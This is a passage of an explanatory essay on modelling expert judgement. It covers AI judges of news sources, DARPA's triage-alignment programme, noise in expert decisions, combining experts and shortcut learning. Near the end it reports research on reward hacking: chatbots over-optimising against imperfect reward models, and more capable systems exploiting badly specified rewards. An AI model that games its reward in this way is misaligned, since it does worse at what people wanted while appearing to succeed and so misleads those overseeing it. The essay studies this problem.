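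| Neutral or not | 160 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 100 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Goldfarb and colleagues wanted an alpha of at least 0.67, which the experts narrowly missed on political lean. F1 combines how often the judge is right when it applies a label with the share of cases deserving that label that it finds. F1 doesn't correct for chance, so readers can't compare the two columns directly.

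A rough conversion is possible for neutrality, where the judge gave the settled answer in 86% of cases. If half the answers were neutral and the judge called half of them neutral, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The corrected figure would then be

(0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72

This is the same as the agreement between the two experts. The judge was probably about as close to the settled label as the experts were to each other, which is a good result for a question as contested as political neutrality.

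The judge did less well on whole answers. When the team averaged source quality within each answer, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores. A news company choosing between two AI models would care more about this figure than about the labels on single sources. Many answers probably cite a similar mix of sources, so a few wrong labels could easily change their ranking.

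Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own scales for source quality from a short description and some examples. The agents' rankings of sources correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.27 and 0.59, compared with 0.76 for the judge. The researchers conclude that expert guidance supplied what the agents lacked. But the judge had the experts' standards, while the agents had to guess them without seeing any labels. The comparison shows that capable models don't automatically arrive at a panel's standards, but not that those standards are better than the agents' or that the interviews were necessary. Giving the agents the labelled examples without the interviews would be a more informative test.

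All five researchers are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds the system. They keep the test questions private so that AI developers can't train on them. They argue that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", an objection that also applies to their own results until someone outside Forum AI repeats the test. They acknowledge that another panel of equally qualified experts might have chosen different labels.

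Written standards don't always have this much effect. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether giving language models an organisation's policy would change how they weighed cues. In credit decisions, the policy had little effect. The five models decided between 44% and 54% of cases correctly, close to chance, while a linear model could reach 71.5%. This may be because the policy reflected past discrimination and the models' training worked against it, or because the task was too hard for them. Unlike a company that just pastes its policy into a prompt, Forum AI's engineers had labelled cases they could use to find and correct their judge's mistakes.

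### In the Moment and decisions without a right answer

DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions on which experts continue to disagree, whereas Forum AI's experts had to settle on one label for each case. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), asked for algorithms that could take over difficult decisions, such as battlefield triage, with no human in the loop. For example, soldiers with little medical training might eventually use a system modelled on a group of experienced medics. A surgeon commanding a field hospital might have a system adjusted to decide as she would, since she would probably be held responsible for its decisions.

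The call contrasts this with self-driving cars, whose developers can fix the acceptable level of risk in advance because the rules of the road rarely change. A commander's priorities may change during a single operation. Turek, who ran the programme, notes that people often judge whether to trust an automated system by its error rate. Nobody can calculate an error rate if experts can't agree on the right answer. DARPA therefore wanted to measure the medic and the algorithm on the same attributes and calculate how closely they match.

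The researchers first had to choose the attributes. Hu and colleagues drew the six in their 2024 triage dataset from earlier research and from interviews with triage experts. The later evaluation by McVay and colleagues used four:

- **Merit focus** is how much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation counts.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far a medic favours members of his or her own unit.
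- **Personal safety** is how much weight a medic gives to his or her own safety.
- **Search or stay** is the tendency to look for more casualties instead of treating the current one.

### One scenario and two medics

In one of Hu and colleagues' test scenarios, the only ambulance medic in a rural area has just loaded a seriously injured man when her partner reports a second patient, a shop clerk in equally serious condition. The police say the man in the ambulance is an armed robber who shot the clerk. The ambulance has room for only one patient, so the medic has to choose on grounds other than the severity of their injuries.

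The dataset labels taking the robber as high in continuing care and taking the clerk as low. Continuing care is the preference for staying with a current patient. When the researchers told a Llama 2 model to value it highly, the model chose to take the robber and gave the reason that he was already under treatment. Its answer also proposed calling a second ambulance for the clerk, although the scenario doesn't mention one.

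In this early version, the language model read a description of the attribute and picked an option. Kitware, the company that develops these algorithms for DARPA, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the language model now only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and that a formula then picks the option closest to the target person's profile.

The case of the robber and the clerk can illustrate this, using invented numbers and a second attribute, moral desert (the tendency to favour patients who behaved well).

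| | Continuing care | Moral desert |
|---|---|---|
| Option: take the robber | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Option: take the clerk | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Profile of medic A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Profile of medic B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If c and m are the two scores, the straight-line distance between an option and a medic is

d = √((c<sub>option</sub> − c<sub>medic</sub>)² + (m<sub>option</sub> − m<sub>medic</sub>)²)

For medic A, the distance to taking the robber is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22, and the distance to taking the clerk is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85, so the system takes the robber. For medic B, the distances are 0.86 and 0.22, so it takes the clerk. The patients and the ratings of the options are the same in both cases, so the different choice is due only to the medic's profile.

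The choice is less secure for a medic who cares a lot about both attributes, because her values conflict and a small difference in the language model's ratings can change which patient goes to hospital. If she scores 0.8 on both, taking the clerk is slightly closer to her scores, at a distance of 0.61 against 0.71 for the robber. But if the model had rated taking the clerk at 0 for continuing care instead of 0.2, the clerk's distance would rise to 0.81 and the system would choose the robber.

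### What a test scenario can measure

Researchers need many scenarios like this one because a single answer can have more than one explanation. A medic who chooses the clerk may attach little importance to staying with a patient, or she may attach a lot but think the robber has forfeited his place. A scenario in which neither patient did anything wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

DARPA asked for a method that needed no more than a few hundred questions in total. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work to understand how humans can develop* (2023) names Soar Technology as one of two companies chosen to work on measuring decision-makers. The company's researchers, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), write in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* that an accurate profile seemed to require 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. That was too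 many for their experiments, so they asked fewer and used a statistical technique to turn the answers into a smooth curve. The curve fills the gaps between answers with an assumption, without adding information about the person.

The labels on the options can also be wrong or debatable. Hu and colleagues intended the labels to be obvious, and had each scenario's author label the options and at least one other researcher check them. In another scenario, a medic with an inexperienced colleague faces six casualties. He can treat three himself and leave three to the colleague, which gives his own patients a high chance of survival and the colleague's a low one. Or the two can treat all six together, which gives each a moderate chance. The dataset labels the first option as the risk-averse choice.

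Suppose that a high chance means 90%, a moderate one 50% and a low one 10%. On average, three patients survive whether the medics split the patients or treat them together. If the patients' fates are independent, the number of survivors has a standard deviation of 0.73 when the medics split them and 1.22 when they treat them together. The dataset's definition of risk concerns variation in outcomes, so splitting is less risky. But a cautious medic might easily refuse to leave three people with a beginner, and the test would then record him as tolerant of risk.

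Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), an outside team, report in *DecisionFlow* that the 62 scenarios contained "frequent alignment errors". They revised the scenarios and expanded the set to 200, which people then checked.

### The alignment score

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a method for handling expert disagreement that the agency borrowed from medical imaging. Radiologists often outline the same diseased area slightly differently, so researchers test an algorithm by checking whether its outline falls within the spread of the human outlines. Similarly, DARPA wanted to place a pool of trusted medics on a map of attributes and check whether an algorithm's answers put it in the same region. The score would run from 0 for no alignment to 1 for full alignment.

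The planned evaluation pool was three to five people, which is very few for estimating a spread. Averaging their judgements could also be misleading. If half the medics always consider merit and the other half never do, an algorithm that sometimes considers it resembles none of them. In its call, the programme asked applicants how their score would treat a pool that falls into separate groups. For its second phase, it planned to match individual medics instead of a pool.

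Cohn and colleagues measure closeness with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions, P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, so subtracting it from 1 gives a score on DARPA's scale.

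In a simplified case with two possible answers, suppose a medic favours the more deserving patient in 80% of scenarios. An algorithm that does so in 70% of scenarios scores 0.99. An algorithm that does so in only 20% still scores 0.72, although it must disagree with the medic in at least 60% of scenarios. A score of 0.72 therefore looks better than it is, and readers need to know how other people and algorithms score to interpret it.

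This kind of score also compares overall tendencies instead of individual decisions, so an algorithm can match a medic's profile closely without making the same choices. For example, two decision-makers who each favour the deserving patient in 80% of scenarios would get a perfect score, yet they could disagree in up to 40% of them. The real profiles have more possible values than this example, but the same applies to them.

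### How well models follow a setting

Hu and colleagues tested whether language models could follow these settings. They told each model to act as someone high or low on an attribute and counted how often it picked the option with the matching label. The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 80% for high settings and 76% for low ones.

They improved on this by asking the model ten times, five with the desired setting and five with the opposite one, and subtracting the second set of votes from the first. Suppose the desired setting is low continuing care, which matches choosing the clerk, but the model tends to pick the robber. It picks the robber three times and the clerk twice with the low setting, and the robber all five times with the high setting. A majority vote under the low setting alone would select the robber, but after subtraction the robber has 3 − 5 = −2 votes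 and the clerk has 2 − 0 = 2, so the clerk is selected. The subtraction removes the preference the model has regardless of the setting. It raised the Llama model's accuracy to 83% and 86%, but a weaker model, Falcon, stayed below 50%.

*ALIGN* describes software for comparing such methods side by side. In its example of the injured thief, a model with moral desert set to high first treats the person who tried to stop him and cites that person's greater "moral merit". Across the dataset, four newer language models matched between 66% and 75% of the labels when given a setting, and about 50% without one. A model that ignores the setting gives the same answer both times, so it matches either the high label or the low one and scores about 50% without choosing at random. Some attributes have so few scenarios that one answer changes their result by 17 percentage points.

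Models are worse at imitating someone with a low score on an attribute. On the revised scenarios, Chen and colleagues' own method with GPT-4o matched 90.5% of the high labels but only 68% of the low ones. Several of the attributes are virtues such as fairness, and models may default to the high option, as Hu and colleagues suspected. This could make it difficult to imitate a medic who openly favours her own unit. The models in these tests date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

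Real medics are rarely at either extreme, so the high and low labels are only a first test. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which presents Kitware's newer method, calls for benchmarks that cover a whole range of attribute values. In the latest evaluation, McVay and colleagues set the algorithms to match profiles of actual participants on all four attributes. The adjusted algorithms came significantly closer to those profiles than the unadjusted ones.

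### Whether medics would delegate

DARPA's current programme page, *In the Moment*, describes the research as a study of whether alignment with a person affects that person's willingness to delegate. McVay and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They measured the attributes of 64 American military medical staff, mostly combat medics, then showed each participant decisions from an algorithm with a similar profile, one with a dissimilar profile, and one with no adjustment. Participants rated how much they trusted each algorithm.

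Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in the ratings. This is compatible with participants preferring the aligned algorithm to the unadjusted one in 85% of choices, because even a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice. Someone who rates two systems at 3.6 and 3.5 will pick the first, however little she trusts either.

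The 85% also equals the programme's target for its second phase, which began in April 2025 and added cybersecurity to triage. Kitware gives that target as a preference for aligned over baseline systems, up from 60% in the first phase, but its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. Delegating 85% of decisions would be a much stronger result. The participants had to pick one of two algorithms, so their choices don't show how often they would have preferred to decide for themselves or to ask a colleague.

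British researchers have since tried the American methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, describes an October 2025 trial with medics at two bases. The team measured the medics' attributes with desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, and showed them decisions from a supposed lead medic whose priorities were either similar to or different from their own. The participants learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. Hiding this isolates the effect of similar priorities, but it means the trial can't show whether participants would have delegated to a medic they knew was an AI. As of March 2026, Dstl had not published its analysis.

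A medic may be wrong to hand over a decision even if she does so knowingly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when a person should delegate, rather than when she is willing to. It proves that if a person's values differ from a system's, being willing to hand over any decision that arises requires near-perfect alignment, even when both face the same range of problems. A medic who hands over only one narrow type of decision might not need so close a match, but she would need to know how the system behaves on that type. The American participants picked the closer of two algorithms, but even that one may not have been close enough to make decisions about their patients.

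## What direct modelling assumes

The American medics preferred the algorithm that matched their own decisions more closely. A medic who lets such an algorithm treat real casualties assumes that it will have the information she would have, that her test answers were stable and realistic, that she is a good person to copy, and that it will keep deciding as she would. If the algorithm represents a group of medics, she also assumes that its builders combined their disagreements sensibly. A model can get a high agreement score even when some of these assumptions are false.

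### The model has the expert's information

A judgement model can reproduce an expert's decision only if its cues include the information she used. This assumption fails if she notices that a patient is struggling to finish his sentences but nobody records it.

Researchers can't list everything an expert noticed, but they can compare tasks in which they gave judges the cues with tasks in which judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth made this comparison in the 2007 version of their review, using C, the term in the lens model equation that measures useful knowledge the linear model missed. C averaged 0.03 when researchers supplied the cues and 0.13 when judges gathered them. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that the judges who gathered cues used information the researchers had left out. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because many experimental papers didn't report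 C and the review counted the missing values as zero.

In tasks with more than three cues, judges who gathered the cues themselves were more accurate than judges who were given them, at 0.62 against 0.46. They weighted the cues better but applied their weights less consistently. The two groups of studies used different tasks, so gathering the cues may not explain the difference. Still, we would expect this difference if working from a typed summary leaves out part of what experts are good at.

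A modeller can reply that the missing information usually matters less to accuracy than the consistency a model adds. In every type of task in the review, the models' estimated accuracy was higher than the judges'. In the earlier example, inconsistency lowered the admissions tutor's accuracy by 0.13, and a C of 0.13 would restore only about 0.05.

This reply is about averages. A rare fact that decides one case in 500 barely changes a correlation, but ignoring it could kill that patient. A hospital could check how much information its model lacks by having some doctors decide cases at the bedside and others decide the same cases from the model's inputs alone. If the two groups disagree much more than two doctors at the same bedside do, the inputs probably leave out something important.

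### The expert would give the same answer again

Modellers usually record one answer per case and treat it as the expert's answer. This is a mistake if she would decide the same case differently next month. Little research has measured how often that happens. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same cases twice and called our knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

In one of the better studies, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them so. They repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that two prints came from different fingers. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", and the changes were concentrated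 on certain difficult pairs. Ulery and colleagues think much of the variation comes from having to put borderline cases into categories.

In the retests, examiners repeated none of the four false matches but 30% of the false exclusions. A model fitted to many decisions would tend to leave out the mistakes that experts make only once and reproduce the ones they repeat.

Surgeons appear to be less consistent. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Rutkow and colleagues asked surgeons about 19 test cases twice. At least 20% of the answers changed on 12 of the cases. Only two cases had fewer than 10% of answers change.

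Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, which brought this subject to a wide audience, defines noise as unwanted variability in professional judgements. They measure it with a noise audit, in which many professionals in an organisation independently judge the same cases. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), an audit of an insurance company found a median difference of 55% between the prices its underwriters set for identical policies, and 43% between claims adjusters' assessments of identical claims. When the three asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

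These figures compare different people, so they don't show how often one underwriter would change her own price. The book separates three kinds of noise:

- **Level noise** means that some people are harsher or more generous than others on average.
- **Pattern noise** means that people respond differently to particular cases.
- **Occasion noise** means that the same person judges the same case differently at different times.

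Occasion noise is the problem for someone modelling a single expert. Level noise and pattern noise become important when a modeller combines several experts.

Goldberg wanted a model of the expert to remove occasion noise, so modellers can cite this noise as a reason to use such a model. Sibony makes a similar point about algorithms in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, but warns that an algorithm trained on biased human judgements may also be biased.

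Noise also makes agreement scores hard to interpret. Suppose a surgeon answers a yes-or-no question in her usual way with probability q, independently each time. The probability that she gives the same answer twice is

q² + (1 − q)²

Suppose a surgeon reverses 25% of her answers when she judges the same cases again. If she gives her usual answer to each case with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.75, and q is about 0.85. A model that always gave her usual answer would agree with only about 85% of her decisions. Without a retest, nobody could tell whether a score of 85% reflected the surgeon's inconsistency or the model's errors. The same problem affects tests of AI systems. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found that noise in the human labels changed the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

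### Made-up cases reveal real decisions

Test scenarios are useful to a modeller only if people decide them as they would decide real cases. Egon Brunswik, the psychologist whose work led to the lens model, argued that psychologists should use a representative sample of the situations people face, just as they try to study a representative sample of people. He called this representative design.

In real cases, cues tend to occur together. Older patients, for example, usually have more illnesses and take more drugs, and an experienced doctor can use one of these facts to guess at the others. If a researcher invents patients by choosing each feature at random, the doctor will face combinations she has never seen, and her usual way of deciding may not work on them.

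Karelaia and Hogarth found that 62% of laboratory studies used cues that were unrelated to one another, while none of the field studies did. Overall, judges were about equally accurate in both settings. When cues were strongly related, accuracy was 0.61 in the field and 0.36 in the laboratory, but one of these figures comes from just seven sets of conditions. This is weak evidence that artificial cases change how well people judge, and it doesn't show whether they change what an expert would decide.

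Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Each person answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session.

In the larger of the two experiments, 82 participants chose the same patient at least 99% of the time on comparisons where almost everyone agreed, but departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on comparisons that divided people. These departures were probably not slips, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. The researchers chose most of the other patients' features at random, which Brunswik would have advised against, so a patient with the most severe obesity in the study could be someone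 expected to work 50 hours a week.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They also trained a separate model on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent way of deciding were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects. For the unstable group, the models also became less accurate as more questions passed after training. This decline appeared for three of the four sessions used to train the models.

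The steadier participants also changed, relying more and more on the factor that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they really thought, or been tired and looking for a shortcut. A modeller would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both produce the same choices.

Interviews can help here, because people give their reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. A hypothetical example is someone who ignores a patient's past drinking unless it exceeded four drinks a day. Four people changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their decisions.

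None of these studies involved transplant surgeons or real kidneys. They show that people's stated choices can be unstable, but not whether a surgeon's answers match what she does at work. The virtual-reality exercise in DARPA's In the Moment programme came closer to testing that.

Invented cases also have an advantage over Brunswik's approach. If nearly all the older patients in a hospital's records have a poor prognosis, no analysis of those records will reveal whether the surgeon cares about age or prognosis. An invented patient who is old but has an excellent prognosis can separate the two. A sensible compromise is to build the model from invented cases and check it against real decisions.

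### The expert is worth copying

A model that copies an expert perfectly is only as good as the expert's usual judgement. Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn those regularities through long practice and good feedback.

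A fire commander sees how a fire behaves within minutes of making a judgement. Someone who picks shares also gets plenty of feedback, but it may contain little to learn from. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is reliable, because people can feel sure of an intuition that has no basis.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of his predictions came true because he was infecting people. A model of this doctor would have matched both his predictions and the outcomes, and a hospital could have taken this as evidence that the model worked.

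The lens model studies offer some support for the two conditions. In field studies, judges were more consistent when the environment was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52). Karelaia and Hogarth also found that judges improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome. They found no evidence that learning the outcomes of past judgements helped. If that is true outside the laboratory, experts may learn less from years of experience than we would expect. But these experiments averaged only about 100 learning trials, and an expert may see that many cases in a week.

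An expert can also deserve trust on one part of a job and not on another. In an earlier test of fingerprint examiners, Ulery and colleagues knew which prints came from the same finger. When the prints came from different fingers and the examiner had judged the crime-scene print good enough to identify someone, examiners made a false match in only 0.1% of comparisons. When the prints came from the same finger, they wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time. Examiners also decide whether a print contains enough detail to reach any conclusion, but no separate fact exists to check that decision against, so Ulery and colleagues used agreement with other examiners instead. Someone modelling an examiner could check the model's matches against the truth, but could only compare its "inconclusive" decisions with other examiners' decisions.

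Supporters of In the Moment could say that Kahneman and Klein's conditions don't apply to their programme, because no amount of feedback will teach a medic whether an armed robber should lose his place in the ambulance. That is a fair reply, but if experience can't show that the medic's answer is correct, the modeller must instead justify copying her by arguing that she has the authority to decide or that the people affected accept her values.

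### Experts who disagree can be combined

A hospital that wants to model a group of experts has to combine their answers into one. This is harmless if every reasonable method leads to the same decision, but the methods often conflict.

In an example with invented numbers, three surgeons estimate the chance that a patient has appendicitis. Surgeon A says 90%, B says 20% and C says 25%. The hospital sends patients home below 30%, keeps them overnight between 30% and 60%, and operates above 60%. A was much more accurate than the others on past cases with known diagnoses, so weights based on tested accuracy are 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for C.

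| Method | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average the estimates | (90 + 20 + 25) / 3 = 45% | Keep her overnight |
| Majority vote | Two of three would send her home | Send her home |
| Weight by tested accuracy | 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 69.5% | Operate |
| Model surgeon A only | 90% | Operate |
| Model surgeon C only | 25% | Send her home |

Averaging produces a decision none of the surgeons would have made. That decision may still be the best, because averaging cancels some of their random errors, as it did for Goldberg's 29 clinicians. But if surgeon A noticed something the others missed, averaging discards much of what A knows.

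A study of skin cancer shows how much the rule for combining experts' judgements can matter. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight expert pathologists review images of 792 suspicious lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. For the other 72, the team used the most experienced pathologist's diagnosis.

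That pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, including in 37 of the 72 undecided cases. This one person's decisions determined a third of the labels for the thinnest invasive melanomas in the final data. The team published the data partly to help people develop AI tools. A model trained on these labels would learn the majority's judgement on most lesions and one pathologist's judgement on many of the hardest.

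Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the classical model, a method for weighting experts by their tested accuracy. Experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, they give a range instead of a single number. If an expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall below the 5% point she gives about one time in 20. She also scores better for narrow ranges, because a very wide range can contain the true value without being informative. Her weight is the product of her calibration and narrowness scores, but experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.

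Across 33 studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts would fail a conventional statistical test of calibration. In 26 of the studies, Cooke's weighting scored better than two simpler ways of combining the experts' judgements. Those comparisons used the same questions that set the weights, which favours his method, but it also outperformed equal weighting on questions held back for testing. Asking experts to rate one another is not a good substitute, because in the few studies that tried it, their ratings were negatively correlated with their colleagues' performance.

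Discussion doesn't always bring experts' estimates closer together either. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* reports how seven experts estimated disease risks for the sihek, a kingfisher that conservationists were preparing to release. Their best guesses differed by between 94% and 151% on average, depending on the disease. After a second round, they differed more than before on nine of the 20 quantities and less on seven.

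A modeller can partly address disagreement among experts by settling it before training, as Goldfarb and colleagues did with their panel on news sources, or by having the model report how divided the experts would be. Cooke's weighting is harder to use for moral decisions because there are no questions with known answers on which to test the experts. If two medics disagree about whether a patient's past behaviour should count, we can't test which of them is better calibrated. Somebody has to decide whether to settle the disagreement by a vote, a compromise or the judgement of a named person, and the model will then apply that choice to every patient.

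### The model has learned the judgement and will keep it

A model can agree with experts for the wrong reasons. In shortcut learning, the model relies on a pattern that gives the right answer in the data but has little to do with the decision. It may then fail in use on cases where the pattern is missing.

Court decisions are a good place to look for shortcuts because most of the available text was written after the judge had decided. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether claims in UK employment tribunals had won, lost or ended in some other way. They used 33,158 claims and gave the models a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. The summaries came from the tribunals' written decisions, so a phrase such as "claimant failed to" could give away the result.

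The researchers' best model used 5,000 phrases, and they used a language model to pick out 200 of these that might reveal the outcome. They then compared several versions of their best model with two law PhD students who specialised in employment law and saw the same summaries. The scores are F1 averaged over the three outcomes, multiplied by 100.

| Who or what predicted the outcome | Score |
|---|---|
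| Law PhD students | About 51 |
| Best model, all phrases | 62.3 |
| Model trained on the 200 suspect phrases only | 56.1 |
| Best model, suspect phrases removed only for the test | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the suspect phrases | 61.6 |

A model that used only the suspect phrases outscored the PhD students, so a high score on this task is weak evidence of legal understanding. But the retrained model lost less than one point, which Watson and colleagues take as evidence that useful information remains after the shortcuts are removed.

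That conclusion depends on how good the list of phrases is. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73%. The language model agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%, so the retrained model may still have had many giveaways. The list also includes "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, so some of the suspect phrases may have been legitimate cues. The best test would use only documents written before the hearing, but researchers can rarely get them.

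An average score can also hide the cases a model hasn't learned. Goldfarb and colleagues' automated judge achieved an F1 of 0.81 on types of news source, but 0.75 when all six types counted equally, so it was worse at some of the less common types.

A model that has learned the right pattern may still apply it inconsistently. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked small language models for the probability of an event, then gave them the same evidence and the costs of a wrong decision. In one example, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000. Helping is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is at least 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. The costs should change the decision but not the estimated chance. The models changed their estimates anyway, and sometimes chose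 actions that didn't follow from them. Further training reduced both problems, including on subjects not in the training data. The estimates were the models' own, but a small model built to copy a doctor's estimates could have the same weakness.

### What happens when a system is trained to please the model

Using a judgement model to train another system is its most demanding test. Companies have trained many chatbots this way. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward model that predicts these preferences. The reward model then stands in for the human raters, who could not read all of the millions of answers that training produces.

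A reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. Training changes the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

Training will find any answers that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose expert tutors tend to prefer replies that encourage the child, and a reward model learns to give points for praise. That works well on ordinary replies, where a little praise usually accompanies a good explanation. But a chatbot trained to maximise the score may keep adding praise until there is hardly any mathematics left, with the score still rising after the tutors would have started to object. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

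Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Paying people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. They could then optimise a system against an imitation and use the large model to measure the "true" score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that the true score rose at first and then fell as the system moved further from its starting point.

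The simplest way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in the true score, d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the system has moved (the KL divergence), and α and β are constants estimated from the data. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gain reaches its maximum of 1 when d is 2. By the time d is 4, the gain has fallen back to zero, and all the apparent improvement since the start is an error in the reward model.

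*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found higher true scores with larger reward models, while the size of the system being trained made little difference across the two sizes tested. Training methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model also over-optimise, although a model with 6.9 billion parameters did so less than one with 1 billion. The paper also cites evidence that more capable systems often exploit a badly specified reward more effectively, getting a higher score while doing worse at what people wanted. Modelling the raters better therefore helps, but a more capable optimiser may find more of the rater model's mistakes.

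Developers can also collect new human feedback and retrain the reward model on it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that doing this repeatedly slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller improvement than the last.

Someone who only wants a second opinion from a model of a doctor can fairly say that nobody is optimising against it, but that may not stay true. If a university used a model of its admissions tutor, applicants would soon try to learn what gets a good result from the model, and companies would sell them advice. The model could then become less accurate even though neither it nor the tutor had changed. To notice this, the university would have to keep asking the tutor to read some applications herself.

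## Whether the person makes the model's decisions better

Suppose the university goes further and shows its admissions tutor every application alongside the model's prediction and lets her make the final choice. People who favour decision support expect her and the model together to do better than either would alone. Luo and colleagues, for example, think machines are weak at contextual reasoning and ethical judgement, while people can't cope unaided with complex, fast-changing problems, so each should make up for the other's limits. Sceptics reply that few people have checked whether this happens. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that companies and officials use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without evidence that the human has any effect.

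The two sides often have different comparisons in mind. A hospital that will keep its doctors regardless needs to know whether they decide better with a system than without one, while a hospital that could let the system decide alone needs to know whether adding a doctor would improve the decisions. In experiments so far, people have on average done better with a system than without one, but adding a person has not on average improved on the system alone.

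### The broken leg

Meehl's 1954 book contains the best-known argument for letting a person overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone who knows about this one should ignore the formula.

People who are free to override a formula find too many "broken leg" exceptions. A doctor may think a patient is exceptional because of a fact that the formula has already counted, or one that makes no difference to the outcome. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study by Leli and Filskov in which a statistical rule correctly identified 83% of cases when diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. Experienced clinicians identified 58% on their own and 75% when they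 could see the rule's answer. They would have scored eight points higher by copying the rule every time.

Some simple arithmetic shows what a person has to do to improve on a model. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that she corrects, and h the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Then

accuracy together = a + (1 − a)c − ah

The person improves on the model only if c/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where c is the share of the model's mistakes she corrects, h is the share of its correct answers she spoils, and a is its accuracy. The ratio c/h must exceed 2.7 if the model is right 73% of the time, and 19 if it is right 95% of the time. Someone who corrects half the mistakes and spoils 5% of the correct answers would therefore raise the first model's accuracy to 83% but lower the second's to 93%.

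This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the doctor's corrections save lives and her needless overrides only lead to extra blood tests, she may be worth having even though she lowers the accuracy.

### What the pooled experiments found

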